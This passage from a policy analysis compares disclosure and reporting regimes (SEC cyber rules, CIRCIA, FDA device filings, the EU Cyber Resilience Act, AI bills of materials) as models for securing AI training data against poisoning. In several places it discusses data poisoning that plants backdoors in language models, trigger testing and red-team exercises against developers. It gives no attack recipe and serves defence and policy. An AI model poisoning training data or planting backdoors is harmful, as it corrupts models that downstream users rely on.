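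Banerjee and Aarne want the US Department of Homeland Security to set up an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. Companies in finance and other sectors already use ISACs to warn one another about attacks. The AI centre's members would include the leading AI developers, the companies that run their data centres, and agencies such as the NSA and the FBI, which would contribute intelligence about who is behind an attack. The developers already have an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but it doesn't include the government or give companies the legal protection they would need to share sensitive details.

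The White House's AI Action Plan also called for an AI-ISAC, though Banerjee and Aarne object that it would serve critical infrastructure operators that use AI, not AI developers. The center was still in development in February, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive quoted an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as saying that the government wanted "to get that relationship right".

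Other channels exist, but none was designed for data poisoning. A January 2025 CISA playbook explains how AI companies can voluntarily share information about cybersecurity incidents. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software flaws that advanced AI finds, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). CISA, which has the most experience of this work, is missing from the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

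Companies also worry that exchanging information with competitors could get them into trouble under antitrust rules. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that the existing exemptions cover attacks such as data poisoning, and they want the government to create an explicit one. Recent experience in other sectors suggests that legal protection matters. A new federal council for sharing information about threats to critical infrastructure lacks the protections that companies had counted on to speak candidly, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. In November, infrastructure operators asked Congress for a ten-year renewal of the main law on sharing cybersecurity information, according to Geller (2026), *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*.

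Even a well-protected centre could share only the attacks that somebody had noticed. A developer that never checks its data would have nothing to report, just like one that checks thoroughly and finds nothing. Threat reports are therefore a good addition to disclosure but can't replace it.

### Attack exercises and voluntary standards

Government-led testing can reveal whether defences work without disclosing to the public how they work. Banerjee and Aarne use as a model a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team attacked US military networks using only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment. The exercise showed that the defences were inadequate, which led to the creation of what became US Cyber Command.

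In their version, teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into a developer's data stores and computing clusters, and private security firms would try to poison its models. The firms would work on copies of the training systems, because an attack on a real training run could ruin it at a cost of millions of dollars. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second, before any exercise became compulsory. The results would be classified, but all the participants would receive anonymised lessons.

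Banerjee and Aarne say they don't know how to test the poisoning of pretraining data realistically, because its effects have to survive all the later training. The government does have people who test models, and more than ten agencies take part in a federal taskforce on the national security risks of AI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

Classified results would be useful to the government when it buys AI, but a hospital or a bank would never see them. A law could require developers to state publicly whether and when they had taken part in an exercise. This would tell the public a little more and would be of very little use to attackers.

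For everyday practice, Banerjee and Aarne prefer voluntary NIST standards to compulsory audits, so that companies can choose protections that suit their risks and government buyers have something to measure them against. The standards would cover theft and tampering together, at three levels:

| Level | Attackers that the developer should withstand | Their approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal gangs, terrorists and disgruntled employees | 10 people and up to $1 million |
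| 2 | Ordinary operations by capable intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| 3 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

Only the first level could be ready soon, since Banerjee and Aarne think the other two need further research.

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures so far. In October, CISA, the NSA and other agencies published guidance for frontier developers on securing the isolated environments in which they test models. Johnson (2026) stresses in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance is voluntary. Two days earlier, Johnson had reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wanted the administration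 to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory.

If developers don't have to disclose whether they follow a voluntary standard, a careless one can ignore it without its customers finding out. A legislature could keep the standard voluntary but require each developer to publish which level it meets for training data, if any, and who confirmed it. Customers could compare developers using a statement that an auditor had confirmed Level 1 in March, and attackers would learn nothing from it about how to get past the filter.

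## The US securities rule on cybersecurity disclosure

Before anyone proposed a training data clause, companies had warned a US regulator that disclosing their security practices could help attackers. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, proposed that listed companies describe how they manage cyber risk and report serious attacks. It received more than 150 comment letters, and some commenters predicted that the disclosures would give hackers a road map. The SEC removed much of the detail from the proposed requirements and adopted the rest on 26 July 2023 by three votes to two, according to Mintz's *SEC Adopts Final Cybersecurity Rules for Public Companies* (2023). Companies have filed under the rule for almost three years, and their filings provide some evidence of what companies write when the law requires them to describe their defences.

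### What listed companies must disclose

A company must describe in its annual report any processes it has for assessing, identifying and managing material risks from cyber threats, in enough detail for a reasonable investor to understand those processes. It must also explain how its board oversees these risks and what its managers do about them.

The company must file a public report on a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, which roughly means that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. The deadline runs from that decision rather than from the discovery of the incident, but the company may not delay the decision unreasonably. In the release that adopted the rule, the SEC (2023) explains that deliberately postponing the meeting of the board committee responsible for the decision would be an unreasonable delay.

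The rule defines an incident as an unauthorised event, on or through systems that the company owns or uses, that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. This definition is wider than most of those in the state frontier laws, because it covers tampering with any data and doesn't require harm to a person. An insider who poisoned a listed developer's training data would cause an incident, but someone who put poisoned data on a public web page probably would not, because they never access the developer's systems without permission.

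### What the SEC removed from its proposal

| Subject | What companies would have had to disclose under the 2022 proposal | What they must disclose under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data affected by an incident | Whether anyone stole, altered or accessed data | Only what is material about the incident |
| Repairs after an incident | Whether the company has fixed the problem or is fixing it | Nothing specific |
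| Effects of an incident | Effects on operations | Material impact, including on finances |
| Prevention and detection | Whether the company acts to prevent, detect and limit incidents | Nothing specific |
| Recovery plans | Whether it has them | Nothing specific |
| Lessons from past incidents | Whether they led to changes in policies or technology | Nothing specific |
| Suppliers | Policies on their risks, how security affects the choice of supplier, and how contracts reduce the risk | Whether it has processes to oversee material risks |
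| Outside assessors | Whether it uses them | The same |

The SEC agreed with its critics that extensive public detail about a company's defences could help attackers. It replaced "policies and procedures" with "processes" to avoid drawing out operational details that attackers could use. A company reporting an incident may also omit specific or technical information about its planned response, its systems or their possible weaknesses if that detail would hinder the response or repair.

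The SEC rejected other objections. Some companies wanted to wait until they had contained an attack, because an early report might alert the attacker. The SEC conceded that some risk remained but thought investors' need for timely information justified it. It also refused to exempt incidents on suppliers' systems, since investors would care about a serious breach of a company's data whoever owned the server. Other critics feared that the rule would stop companies from warning one another about threats. The SEC replied that a company may alert similar companies and the government as soon as it discovers an incident, before it has judged whether the incident is material.

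Only the US Attorney General can delay a report for security reasons. The delay can last up to 30 days, and then up to 30 more, if immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. In extraordinary circumstances, a risk to national security can justify up to another 60 days, for a maximum of 120. The SEC has to agree to any delay beyond that.

At least one industry group, the Cybersecurity Coalition, was more favorable to the annual descriptions than to the incident reports. It supported disclosure of how companies manage cyber risk but worried about early reports of attacks that companies had not yet contained, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures*.

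Some commenters wanted companies to also disclose measurements of cyber risk in the annual descriptions, along with whether an outsider had audited their security programme and whether they followed NIST's cybersecurity framework. The SEC declined, partly because nobody had identified a measurement suitable for every company. Supporters of a training data clause could at least propose measuring the share of planted samples that a filter catches.

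Commenters also disagreed about whether companies with no security policies should have to say so. One argued that investors "should not be left to intuit the meaning of a company's silence". Another warned that attackers might target companies that admitted having none. The SEC let such companies stay silent and expected investors to notice if a company described a serious risk but no process for managing it. That is a lot to expect of investors, so a frontier law could instead require developers to answer yes or no for each security practice.

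### What companies wrote

Haapamäki and Sihvonen, in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (2026), analysed 3,440 of the annual descriptions that companies filed in 2024, the rule's first full year. The descriptions averaged 739 words. To measure padding, they had a language model summarise each description, and the summaries were on average 59% shorter. To measure specificity, they used software to count names, dates, numbers and similar details, and found about one for every 20 words.

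Neither measure is ideal. A model can shorten almost any text, and the same test had found more padding in the part of companies' annual reports where managers discuss the business. A description can also score well for specificity by naming a board committee, which doesn't show whether the company's defences work.

Large companies wrote longer and more specific descriptions, but with more padding. Companies whose annual reports contained more legal language, a sign of litigation risk, wrote shorter and vaguer ones. Companies also tended to write descriptions similar to those of their closest competitors. Neither a past attack nor a known weakness in computer controls made a measurable difference to the descriptions, so a reader couldn't use their length or detail to tell a company with a poor record from one with a clean record.

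However, the rule produced new information. Haapamäki and Sihvonen trained a program to sort sentences by topic and compared the new descriptions with companies' existing warnings about cyber risk. About three-quarters of the sentences in the old warnings described possible threats, mostly in generic terms. In the new descriptions, 43% of the sentences covered processes for managing risk, 20% covered the board's oversight and 13% covered the role of managers. The typical company kept its old warnings and added 29 sentences.

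The four industry experts whom Haapamäki and Sihvonen interviewed thought the main benefit was internal, because companies had to document who was responsible for what. They saw the published text mostly as a compliance exercise. A developer that had to describe its training data security might discover that nobody was in charge of it, even if few people read the description.

### Whether investors or attackers reacted

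Investors showed little interest in the annual descriptions. Haapamäki and Sihvonen examined share prices and trading volume in the three days around 1,204 filings, excluding those that overlapped with an earnings announcement. Longer, more specific or less padded descriptions did not produce a measurably different reaction. In a comparison of American companies with foreign ones that the rule did not cover, analysts also did not ask significantly more about cybersecurity on earnings calls.

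The researchers also checked how often people downloaded descriptions that companies had left out of their annual reports and filed later. Downloads did not rise significantly more than for other late additions, but only 11 companies had filed descriptions late, so the test could have missed a real effect. All these results come from the first year. They also concern investors, so they don't show whether a business customer would have found the descriptions useful.

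Incident reports are rare. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity 8-K Disclosure Two-Year Tracker 2026* (2026) cites a count by the law firm Debevoise, which found that 29 companies had made mandatory reports by 21 May 2026 and 50 had voluntarily reported incidents they had not judged material. The data vendor edgar.tools' *Cybersecurity Disclosures* counts 71 incidents at 48 companies under the mandatory heading by June. The counts may differ partly because some companies at first used the mandatory heading for immaterial incidents. These companies appear to have moved towards the voluntary heading after SEC guidance in May 2024, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025). On either count, fewer than 50 companies made mandatory reports, while more than 5,000 filed annual descriptions in 2024 alone.

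Share prices seem to fall after these reports, but mainly at small companies. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 mandatory filings by 36 companies. Share prices fell by an average of 3.07% from the day before the filing to five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by an average of 7.49%, while shares in larger companies rose by 0.43%.

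Block did not subtract market-wide movements, so some of these changes may have nothing to do with the incidents. He also treated several filings by one company as separate incidents, although companies often file updates on the same incident. With those cautions, the result suggests that reporting a breach would not lower a very large AI developer's share price much.

There is no good evidence on whether attackers used the filings. Neither Block nor Haapamäki and Sihvonen tested for it, and the latter leave the effect on future attacks to later research. Such research could only test the final rule, from which the SEC had already removed the details that worried companies most. A finding of no extra attacks would support publishing short general descriptions, but it wouldn't show that the original proposal was safe.

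### The SolarWinds case

How well a disclosure duty works also depends on what happens to a company that describes its security falsely. The SEC's lawsuit against SolarWinds ended without resolving this question, though it had looked likely to.

In 2020 SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, discovered that Russian hackers had compromised its main product, Orion. On 30 October 2023, the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. The suit concerned statements made before the 2023 rule applied, so the SEC relied on older law against fraud. According to *SEC Enforcement* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, the SEC accused SolarWinds of misleading investors about its security practices and of describing risks as hypothetical. The SEC also argued that the company's weak cybersecurity was a failure of its accounting controls.

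In July 2024 the court dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds and Timothy G. Brown but allowed a narrow set of fraud claims about certain cybersecurity disclosures to continue, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). A year later the two sides told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, though the SEC's commissioners still had to approve the settlement. Instead, on 20 November 2025, the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, so it can't bring the same claims again. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC attributed its decision only to "the exercise of its discretion". SolarWinds and Brown agreed not to seek their legal fees, according to Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds*.

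No court therefore decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud. The 2024 ruling still suggests that a company can face a fraud claim over what it tells the public about its security. The SEC had earlier indicated that it would go to trial, and Freshfields notes that the agency changed course after a new enforcement director arrived. A duty to be truthful is less effective if enforcement depends on who runs one agency. The state frontier laws have the same weakness, since only the attorney general can sue for the fines.

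American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that the case also made industry leaders fear the SEC would "weaponize" internal risk assessments and so discourage security officers from recording problems. Tests of poisoning filters would produce this kind of record. If a developer published that its filter caught 99% of planted samples while an internal test showed 90%, the internal test would be the best evidence against it. A developer might then prefer not to test, which strengthens the case for requiring a minimum number of tests.

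### Confidential reports under CIRCIA

Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), companies that run critical infrastructure will have to report major incidents to CISA, which may share the reports with other federal agencies but may publish the information only in anonymised form. The SEC considered whether its own rule would conflict with CIRCIA and concluded that the two have different purposes, since CIRCIA helps the government respond to attacks while the SEC's rule informs investors.

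| | SEC incident rule | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Listed companies | Critical infrastructure companies |
| What they report | Incidents that are material to investors | Substantial incidents and ransom payments |
| Deadline | Four business days after judging the incident material | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for ransom payments |
| Who can read the report | Everyone | Federal agencies |
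| Latest known status in 2026 | In force | Final rule awaiting White House review in November |

CIRCIA's reporting duty has taken much longer to arrive, and reporting under the law is still voluntary more than four years after Congress passed it. CISA missed Congress's deadline for the detailed rule and then planned to finish it by September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October, with the question of which companies it covers still open. The review was still pending on 10 November, when Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) described changes to the form that companies can already use to report incidents.

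The SEC's rule has survived so far, despite opposition. In May 2025 the American Bankers Association and other banking groups asked the SEC to repeal the requirement to report incidents, according to *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update* (2026). Companies were still filing these reports in July 2026, when the drug maker Amgen disclosed that intruders had accessed patients' health information, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from the data company sec-api.io. The SEC is cutting back other disclosures. In November it proposed simplifying the executive pay disclosure rules, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). It does not appear to have made a similar proposal on cybersecurity.

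A confidential system like CIRCIA's would suit the developer that finds 200 poisoned examples in a vendor's delivery. An agency could warn the vendor's other customers without naming the developer that reported the problem. But customers of a model already trained on the examples would learn nothing from the report, because only officials could read it.

### Important to investors, or to people who rely on the model

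The SEC's rule would not require the developer to report those 200 examples publicly either, although they might well count as an incident. If the developer deleted them before training, the discovery would hardly matter to its shareholders.

The same could be true of a backdoor in a finished model. If it made the model write insecure code for a few hundred small businesses, the harm to them would be serious, but a company with $100 billion in revenue might reasonably decide that it was not material. Damage to reputation can also make an incident material, so a backdoor might qualify if it became widely known, in which case the company would be reporting it to investors because the public already knew. On the other hand, the theft of a secret dataset could be highly material to a developer's share price without making its model any less safe.

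A frontier law that borrowed the SEC's four-day deadline would therefore need a different trigger, such as good reason to believe that poisoned data had affected a model in use. It would also need to cover developers without listed shares.

The annual descriptions are also of limited use to a model's customers. They cover board oversight of cyber risk, which an investor may want to know about, but the SEC chose not to require the kind of detail a hospital needs when choosing a model, such as whether the developer tests its filters and what the tests found.

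After the break-in at the data vendor Mercor, Intelligize asked in *When "We'll Lock It Up" Stops Working* whether companies' annual cybersecurity disclosures account for such events. A listed developer that bought data from Mercor would have to disclose whether it has processes to oversee material risks from suppliers, but it wouldn't have to name Mercor or describe the checks. If the break-in had exposed or altered the developer's data, the developer would have to decide whether this was material. But the SEC generally lets companies base that decision on what a supplier tells them through normal channels, so the developer would have no duty to ask for Mercor's logs.

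## Security filings for medical devices and other software products

A US law requires makers of connected medical devices, such as infusion pumps, to send a regulator a list of a device's software before selling the device, and official guidance tells them to give customers the list too. A hospital can therefore learn much more about the software in a new pump than about an AI model from its developer's SEC filings. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has similar rules for a much wider range of products, and until January 2026 the US government required its software suppliers to vouch for how they built their products. All three sets of rules cover how a product is made, so they are closer to a training data clause than the SEC's rule is.

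### What makers of connected medical devices must file

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. The section covers medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether devices may go on sale, interprets the connection criterion broadly and counts a device with a USB port as able to connect.

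*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the maker of a medical device to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. The maker must also submit a software bill of materials, which lists the software's components, including commercial and open-source ones. It must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and it must release patches regularly, or as soon as possible for critical flaws.

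In nonbinding guidance, the FDA asks for much more evidence. For each component, the maker should state whether anyone still maintains it, when support ends, what known vulnerabilities it has and how the maker discovered them. The maker should also send reports of penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the device. These reports should cover the testers' expertise and independence, the scope and length of the test, the methods and the results. If an outside firm did the testing, the FDA wants the firm's original report.

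A training data law could easily adapt that list. A developer reporting a test of its poisoning filter would state who wrote the planted samples, whether they were independent of the team that built the filter, how many samples of each kind the test included and how many got through. The FDA does not require source code, so a regulator can evidently review a product's security without holding its most sensitive files. The FDA does, however, want detailed diagrams of how a device connects to other systems.

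The law requires makers to send the FDA the plan and the component list, while the guidance only recommends the rest. Neither calls for makers to publish the filing. The guidance suggests giving users an up-to-date component list, if necessary through a users-only portal. Its examples of information for users don't include the test reports, so a hospital may know which components its pump contains without knowing how well the pump withstood an attack in testing.

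An inadequate filing can keep a device off the market. The FDA puts an electronic application on hold if the cybersecurity section is incomplete, according to its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Reviewers can then ask for more data. Many makers apply by showing that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The guidance gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. If the maker's answers to reviewers were inadequate, the FDA would probably find the software not equivalent to the older product, and the maker could not sell it by that route.

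The state frontier laws have nothing like this. A developer that publishes a poor framework in California risks a fine later, but no official has to approve the framework before the model's release. A company racing its competitors would probably fear a three-month delay more than a $1 million fine. But frontier developers update their models far more often than most device makers redesign a pump, so a full review of every version would be slow. The FDA partly addresses this problem by accepting a reference to the earlier plan and a summary of what has changed when a change is unlikely to affect security.

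### How a bill of materials helps when a component proves vulnerable

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from more than a dozen countries, sets out what the list should contain. For each component it should give the name, producer, version and hash, along with the other components it needs. The attack on LiteLLM, the package that led to the breach at Mercor, shows how a company could use such lists:

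1. Someone discovers that two versions of LiteLLM contain malicious code and publishes the version numbers.
2. The company searches the lists for all its software. A complete list includes the components of components, so the search also finds copies of LiteLLM that another package installed automatically.
3. If the company finds either version, it installs a clean one and uses the hash to confirm that it has the right file. It also changes any passwords that the malicious code could have stolen.
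4. If it finds neither, it can turn its attention elsewhere.

Suppliers can also issue machine-readable advisories about whether a flaw affects their product. A vulnerable component may be harmless if the product never uses the faulty part.

The lists help only after somebody has discovered the problem. They would not have exposed the attack on SolarWinds in 2020, because the hackers inserted their code into the company's own product while it was being built. Customers received the code in an ordinary signed update, and a list of the product's components would have looked normal. Poisoned training data is similar, since the developer unknowingly builds the backdoor into the model.

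### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It entered into force in December 2024, but most of its product rules apply only from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers will have to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2024), said when the negotiations ended that manufacturers do not have to publish the list but must give it to market surveillance authorities on request. These authorities can investigate products and order corrections.

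The Act's annexes, as reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu, have separate requirements to protect the confidentiality and the integrity of data. But these requirements cover data that a product stores, transmits or processes, which mainly means its users' data, not the text a developer used to train a model. It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models that customers use only through a developer's servers.

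One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event, with deadlines given in ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency:

| | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| What it means | Reliable evidence shows that an attacker has used the flaw in someone's system without permission | An event that seriously affects the security of a product |
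| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within a month of the 72-hour notification |

The manufacturer files a single report on an online platform, which goes to the national response team in the country where the manufacturer is based and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team passes it on to other countries where the product is available. In exceptional cases the team can delay this for security reasons, including at the manufacturer's request, and ENISA may at first receive only part of the report. These limits are a sensible precaution, because a platform holding reports of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, just as an office holding filter designs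 would. The public learns about a vulnerability mainly after the manufacturer has fixed it, when ENISA adds it to a European database.

Under these rules, a developer that found the 200 poisoned examples in a vendor's delivery before training would probably have nothing to report, because its product would be unaffected. If it had already sold a model trained on them, and the Act covered that model, it might have to report. ENISA's definition of an incident includes events "capable of negatively affecting" a product's ability to protect data or functions, so a backdoor that nobody had used could count if it was serious enough. Most of the incident definitions in California's law, by contrast, require death or injury. ENISA also plans to let anyone report near misses voluntarily through the platform, so a developer that caught the examples before training could report them there.

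### Attestations from the US government's software suppliers

The third set of rules grew out of the SolarWinds attack and other incidents at the time. The victims included federal agencies, which had installed the tampered product because they trusted its supplier. A presidential order in May 2021 called for better security in the software the government buys. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, told agencies to obtain a statement from suppliers about how the suppliers developed their software, and the White House approved a standard form for it in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

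On the form, a supplier attested that it followed certain secure development practices from a NIST framework, including protecting the systems it used to build the software and keeping provenance records for components. Both practices have close equivalents in training data security. The supplier normally assessed itself, and it sent the form to the government, not the public.

OMB withdrew both memoranda behind the requirement on 23 January 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). OMB complained of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also objected that the policy did not account for insecure hardware and kept agencies from setting requirements that suited them. Agencies may still use the form or ask for a bill of materials, but neither is mandatory, according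 to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). The firm expects more uncertainty for suppliers, which may now face different demands from each agency.

Some in the industry did not find the form a burden. Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that his industry group, SAFECode, mainly objected that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. He thinks any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements and already produce records to prove it. If so, the form added little work for careful suppliers and barely changed what they did. It mattered more for careless suppliers, but they could simply sign it unless someone asked for the records.

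The withdrawal also shows how easily a government can end a duty that rests on a memorandum, since OMB did it in four paragraphs. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the attestations into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Section 524B, by contrast, is a statute, so only Congress can repeal it.

### Who checks, and whether security has improved

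| | Section 524B | Cyber Resilience Act | US supplier attestations, until January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | None for the filing | None for the component list | None |
| What the government receives | Plan, component list and, under the guidance, test reports | Reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents; component list on request from December 2027 | Signed form |
| Who checks | FDA reviewers, before sale | National authorities, if they investigate | The supplier itself |

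There is little public evidence that any of the three has made products more secure. The FDA asks device makers to measure what share of known vulnerabilities they have patched, how long each patch took to develop and how long it took to reach devices in use. Makers send these figures to the FDA with their applications and some annual reports, but the guidance does not ask them to publish the figures. If the FDA published industry-wide averages, outsiders could see whether the figures had improved since 2023.

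The European reporting duty is too new to judge, and ENISA's first report on trends is due by September 2028. Awareness of the Cyber Resilience Act was low before the duty began. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, a higher share than a year earlier. Greenbone sells security software, so it has an interest in alarming its readers, but the survey came from two open-source organisations.

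The standard attestation form was mandatory for less than two years. OMB's description of the forms as "unproven" seems fair, but OMB didn't show that they had failed. To avoid the same dispute over a training data clause, a legislature could have the regulator publish a few industry-wide figures from the start. One such figure, modelled on the FDA's patching times, could be how long developers take to establish whether a model has trained on a source reported as poisoned.

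### A poisoned document has no version and no patch

A bill of materials works for LiteLLM because the package has a name, the bad versions have numbers, and thousands of companies use identical copies, so one warning serves them all. A poisoned web page has an address, but its text can change between one crawler's visit and the next. Developers also clean and cut pages differently before training, so the same page can have a different hash at each company. Searching for the page's address and collection date would usually work better than searching for its hash.

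A frontier developer could easily store and search an index of the documents in its training data. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for the 100 billion documents in a dataset of 100 trillion tokens would total 3.2 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Adding an address and a date for each document might bring the total to around 15 terabytes. However, the risk of copyright lawsuits would discourage the developer from publishing the index.

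The bigger problem is that the developer would have nothing to search for, because there appears to be no public catalogue of poisoned training data. CISA keeps one for software vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and the FDA tells device makers to check it. The NSA and its partners suggest that vendors certify their data as free from known compromised material, but without a catalogue of that material, a vendor would be promising very little. The information sharing centre that Banerjee and Aarne propose could compile one.

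Poisoned training data is also harder to fix than a bad package, which a company can often replace in an afternoon. Deleting a poisoned document from a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it. Finding the document in the index also doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, since 100 documents were not enough to create one reliably in the 250-document experiment. But if the document contains the trigger, as the documents in that experiment did, the developer can test that trigger on the finished model instead of searching for an unknown one.

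The analogy works much better for whole datasets and vendors. They are few enough to list, they have names, and several developers often use the same ones. After the break-in at Mercor, a developer with a good list could have quickly found, within minutes, every delivery from the company and every model trained on any of them. The developer would still have had to work out whether anyone had tampered with the deliveries.

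### Bills of materials for AI

An ordinary software bill of materials may omit training data, because CISA's July guidance allows it to exclude files that are not code. The guidance applies to AI software but adds no fields for AI, and refers readers to separate guidance that cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published in May.

In that guidance, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) describes what a bill of materials for an AI system should record about the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure and its security. It covers datasets used at any point in a model's life, from pretraining to evaluation. These entries matter most for poisoning:

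| Entry | What it records | What it could reveal after a report of poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset name and identifier | A name, and a web address or similar reference | Whether the developer used the dataset |
| Dataset hash | A hash of the dataset file | Whether the developer's copy matches a known bad or good copy |
| Dataset provenance | Sources, collection method, processing and labelling; how any synthetic data was made | Which crawl, supplier or model the data came from |
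| Dataset dependencies | Software used to create and maintain the dataset, and any dataset it derives from | Whether a compromised labelling or filtering tool handled it |
| Security controls | Protective measures, including controls used to curate training data | That the developer has a defence |
| Security metrics | Measures such as resistance to manipulation by outsiders | How well the defence works, if the developer chooses a suitable measure |

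The entry on dependencies goes further than most disclosures that American laws require. A data vendor that filled it in thoroughly would list the software it used to produce each dataset. Its customers could then check for a compromised tool in the vendor's software as well as their own. That would have been useful in March 2026 if Mercor's lists had included LiteLLM.

But surprisingly, the guidance calls for a version and a timestamp only for the AI system and each model, not for datasets. Dates matter a great deal for training data because an attack on Wikipedia might affect the copy from one fortnight and not the next. A developer could mention the date under provenance, but the guidance doesn't list it there, whereas California's AB 2013 does require collection dates. The hash can only partly substitute for a date. It can identify a particular copy of a public dataset if the publisher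 has posted each copy's hash, but it doesn't help with pages the developer crawled itself.

The G7 agencies acknowledge that a bill of materials "by itself is not sufficient" and has to connect to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Those tools exist for the software in an AI system, but developers would need a catalogue of poisoned sources before they could check its training data in the same way, and no such catalogue exists.

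The guidance is voluntary, although Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that it could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act. A frontier law could make part of it compulsory by dividing the information much as the Cyber Resilience Act does. The developer would routinely send the regulator the list of datasets and vendors, with dates, but would keep the full index of documents and hand it over only if the regulator asked.

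Under CISA's guidance, an author who leaves an entry blank should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. Applying this rule to such a list would let a regulator distinguish a developer that is keeping a vendor's name confidential from one that does not know where its data came from.
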